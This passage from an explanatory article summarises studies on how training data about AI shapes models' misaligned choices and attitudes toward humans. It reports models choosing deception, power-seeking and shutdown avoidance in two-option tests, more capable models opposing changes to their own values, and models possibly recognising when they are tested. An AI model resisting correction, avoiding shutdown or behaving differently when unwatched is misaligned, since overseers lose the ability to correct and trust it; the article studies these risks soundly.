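| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about bad AIs made only a small difference, and none in new situations. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, which suggests that what people write about AI influences how models expect an AI to behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect. These documents often described an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so they may have taught the models how to handle such situations. A model that had read little about AI would have seen fewer examples of an AI making either choice.

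Developers don't release models in this raw state, so Tice and colleagues next trained all four to be helpful and safe assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to identify and correct in later training. But some of the harm lasted when they added such stories only near the end of the initial training.

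The experiment has limits. The models were too small to carry out complicated plans, and they only chose between two written options. The researchers trained just one model of each kind, so some differences could be due to chance. The extra training in good behaviour also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

The questions were about deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown, not what the models thought of humans. An AI that was indifferent to humans might do all three. The results are therefore some evidence that frightening stories can make AIs slightly more dangerous, but they don't show that stories about contemptuous machines produce contempt. They better support the case for training AIs on examples of machines treating humans well.

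### From today's assistants to a superior mind

Mazeika and colleagues studied how models' attitudes change as they become more capable, using scores on a general knowledge test to measure capability. More capable models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which seems good for humans. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which would be bad if those values were wrong. Their preferences were more alike, probably because they had learned from much the same text.

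Jotautaitė and colleagues asked 17 models about 1,003 remarks that treated animals as things to use. The models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist but judged only 34% to be wrong. More capable models weren't consistently more critical. For example, three successive versions of Claude condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the remarks.

Extending any of these trends to a superior intelligence would be risky because the models in these studies differed in more than ability. Newer models were usually both more capable and trained differently, so either difference could have caused a change in attitude. Separating the two effects would require comparing models of different ability that had gone through the same training.

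The evidence is most relevant to a superior AI built by similar methods, using human writing and human approval. Such an AI might begin with attitudes like those of today's assistants, which tend to value people far more than dogs and are sometimes willing to rank beings by mental capacity. The resemblance would be weaker if developers used very different methods or left most of the work to earlier AIs. The results are of almost no use in predicting how aliens would regard humans.

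An AI might also treat humans differently if they no longer had power over it, and none of these tests can detect that. Today's assistants run on computers that people own, and their developers can retrain or delete them. Jotautaitė and colleagues also warn that the most recent reasoning models may recognise when they are being tested.

Better evidence would come from giving successive models the same long tasks, in which sparing people makes the goal harder to reach and nobody has told the model to behave well. Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation is a step in this direction, since its agents could run short of what they needed. If more capable models consistently left the humans' supply alone, even when they were desperately short themselves and had no sign that anyone was watching, that would be stronger evidence that they value humans than polite answers are.
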